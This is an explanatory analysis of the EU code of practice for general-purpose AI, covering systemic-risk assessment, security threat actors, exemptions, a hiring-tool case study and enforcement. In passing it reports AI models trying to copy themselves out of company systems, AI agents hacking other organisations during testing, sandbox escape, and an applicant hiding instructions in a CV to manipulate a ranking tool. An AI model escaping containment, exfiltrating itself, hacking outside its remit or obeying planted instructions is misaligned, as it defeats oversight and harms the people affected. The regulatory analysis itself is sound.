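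A company that signs the chapter starts with five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. From these it compiles a list of risks that its model could create and decides which are systemic. It must also include four risks whatever it finds:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
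- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company then writes scenarios showing how each risk might come about. For cyberattacks, a scenario might describe a gang that uses the model to find a flaw in hospital software and locks the records of fifty hospitals at once. The drafters call the next step "risk modelling". They note that many people call this "threat modelling", but they avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

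To build the scenarios, the company considers three groups of possible causes:

| Group | Examples from the chapter | In the hospital scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (what the model can do) | Hacking, persuasion, long-term planning | It can find unknown flaws |
| Propensities (what it tends to do) | Discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, disregard for the law | It seldom asks whether a user has permission to test a system |
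| Affordances and context | Access to tools, number of users, attackers' numbers and motives | It can run programs, and several gangs want ransom money |

An assessor using NIST's framework would check bias and unreliability for their own sake, as trustworthiness properties. The chapter lists them as possible causes of a larger harm, alongside the number and motives of attackers. This combines the two methods more closely than any of the earlier cases, but it means a property matters only if it contributes to a systemic risk. The list also includes only a lack of reliability as a cause, although the hospital gang would benefit from a more reliable model. The company has to cover the risk from greater reliability under capabilities.

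### From scenarios to a decision

The company next gathers evidence, which can include benchmarks, red-team tests, uplift trials and interviews with vulnerable people. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's dangerous abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be, so they have to decide who those attackers are. But the chapter doesn't specify how much detail a scenario needs, so the descriptions could be as vague as those in many companies' safety policies.

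The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It may use numbers or verbal ratings, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Allowing verbal ratings is realistic, given how widely experts' estimates of cyberattack losses varied.

For each of the four compulsory risks, the company sets measurable tiers based mainly on the model's capabilities, and says which safeguards each tier requires. In a template for such policies, METR gives the example of a tier for a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The company must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards that might fail. It may proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and assess it again.

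Unlike the second draft of NIST's guidance on misuse, the code therefore makes companies commit to a limit. Companies still choose the limit, but they have to justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Outside evaluators must also test the model in most cases. They must be financially independent of the company and have relevant expertise. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. By Desai's account, the White House accord has no such rules for its auditors. A company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it looks early for qualified ones and can't find any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

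### The attackers that security must withstand

The chapter describes attackers who want to steal the model more precisely than any others. Each company must state which threat actors its security is meant to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a government. The glossary describes these outsiders as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

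This description is about as precise as Magic's description of its undergraduate hacker, and it applies to every company that signs the code. Companies can add stronger attackers but can't leave this one out. The minimum doesn't explicitly include government hackers, but a company must include any other attackers it expects.

The minimum does include insiders, who can be disgruntled employees, spies, or AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's computers. The precautions range from background checks for staff to sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a model from reaching other systems.

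The chapter describes the people who might misuse a model less precisely than it describes thieves. It mentions "malicious actors" who face lower barriers to making weapons or hacking, but doesn't specify their skills, money or time. The drafters may have had good reason to omit these details, since a thief wants the same thing from every company, whereas a fraudster, a terrorist and a propagandist need different kinds of help. Still, the chapter could have defined a minimum attacker for each of the four compulsory risks, as it does for theft.

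### When a company may compare its model with others

Companies disagree about comparing their models with rivals', and the code allows such comparisons in limited ways. For example, a company doesn't have to protect a model from theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable, since thieves would have little reason to steal a model when they could download a better one.

The other main exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different scenario or know of changes that would materially increase the risk. The company can then skip some of the work, including outside evaluation and publishing a summary of its report.

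The company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. In practice this favours its own earlier models, because it rarely knows enough about a rival's closed one. The rule also limits the gradual build-up of risk that worries Williams and colleagues, because a reference model released after the code must itself have gone through the full assessment. Models already on the market in July 2025 are exempt from this condition, but this weakness matters less as time passes, since few new leading models are as limited as those from early 2025.

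Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether a company could use weaker protections against misuse because a rival had done so, and neither exemption settles the question. The definitions don't help much, because whether a model "significantly" lowers barriers for attackers depends on what it is compared with, and the chapter gives no baseline.

### A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

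Suppose a small company builds a tool that ranks job applications and writes emails to applicants. The tool runs on a large developer's model, and a hospital uses it to hire nurses. The main duties fall on three organisations:

| Organisation | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Assess systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents, and give the tool maker technical documentation | Since August 2025 |
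| Tool maker | Manage the tool's risks and ensure its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | From December 2027 |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool and have competent people oversee it | From December 2027 |

The documentation duty appears in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a law firm's chart. The developer's duties don't end when its model becomes part of somebody else's product, as the European Commission's *Recital 114* explains. But the two assessments would still find different things:

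| Risk | Tool maker's assessment | Model developer's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks women below equally qualified men | Should find it, as a threat to fundamental rights in intended use | May find bias without treating it as systemic |
| An applicant hides text in a CV telling the tool to rank it first | Should find it, as an attack on the tool | May find the general weakness |
| A manager uses the tool to choose whom to dismiss | Should find it, as foreseeable misuse | Would probably miss it |
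| A fraudster with a hospital account sends fake job offers to collect passwords | Might find it | Would probably miss it |
| A novice asks the underlying model for help with a biological weapon | Would miss it | Should find it |
| A thief steals the model's parameters | Would miss it | Should find it |

Both the tool maker and the model's developer could easily leave the fake job offers out of their assessments. The offers have little to do with ranking applications, so the tool maker may not think of them, and they are probably too ordinary for the developer to count as a large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack. Similarly, the university's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only answers questions and drafts emails, so nobody would have to assess it for phishing unless the model's developer thought the fraud could become systemic.

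The first row has a different gap. Suppose 1,000 employers use tools built on the same model, and each tool wrongly rejects 20 qualified women a year. Each tool maker would find a fairly small problem, and only the model's developer could notice that it affects 20,000 women a year. The chapter tells developers to consider how many people use a model. But a systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a much weaker model could be just as biased. The developer could therefore reasonably conclude that the bias, though widespread, is not a systemic risk.

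Incident reporting might reveal problems that both assessments missed. A developer that follows the code has 15 days to report a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights after learning that its model's involvement led to it, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The same reporting system covers discrimination and hacking, even though the assessments treat them very differently.

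### Too narrow or too demanding?

Critics say the code neglects fundamental rights. In March 2025, several lawmakers who had helped negotiate the Act objected that a draft made it voluntary to assess risks to these rights. In the final version, companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but discrimination and privacy are not among the four risks they must always assess in full.

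The code's defenders can reply that it has to follow the Act's definition of systemic risk, and that the duties for high-risk systems are better suited to dealing with a biased hiring tool. The second point is weaker now that those duties have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, the tool maker has no duty under Article 9 to look for the bias, and the model's developer may have no duty to treat it as systemic. Ordinary discrimination laws still apply to employers, but they usually help applicants only after somebody has noticed the unfairness.

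Developers have complained about the burden. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission in some other way that it does. Meta's complaint about uncertainty has some basis, because Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

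The chairs say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. Small companies get simpler procedures, and expensive methods such as uplift trials are optional. The workload seems tolerable for a company that can afford to train a leading model. But the chairs warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or let developers contest it quickly. Otherwise, the AI Office would be asking for disaster scenarios about fairly ordinary models, and the complaint about burden would become more convincing.

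### Enforcement since August 2026

Outsiders can see little of how companies follow the code. Companies send their full model reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Five months after the code came out, SaferAI found that no company had published the likelihood and severity of its scenarios. The code requires companies to estimate both, but the estimates could be in confidential reports, so the finding is only indirect evidence of how companies follow the code.

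The Commission can demand those reports and more. It first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had voluntarily provided documents about incidents in which their AI agents hacked other organisations during testing, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. Its questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

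Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

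Its capacity to examine such cases is less certain. In 2025, the code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that nobody there had the job of tracking new developments at the leading companies, because staff constantly had urgent deadlines.

The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. The code covers them by making loss of control one of its four compulsory risks, so a company can't limit its scenarios to human attackers.

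It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents were being tested. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet Article 55 obliges companies to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", and the code applies both before and after release. The Commission could argue that "development" would mean little in Article 55 if no unreleased model counted. The companies could reply that it refers to further work on models already on the market. If the companies are right, a developer would have to consider how its model might escape from a customer's computer, but the Act might not apply if an unreleased model escaped from the developer's own computers.
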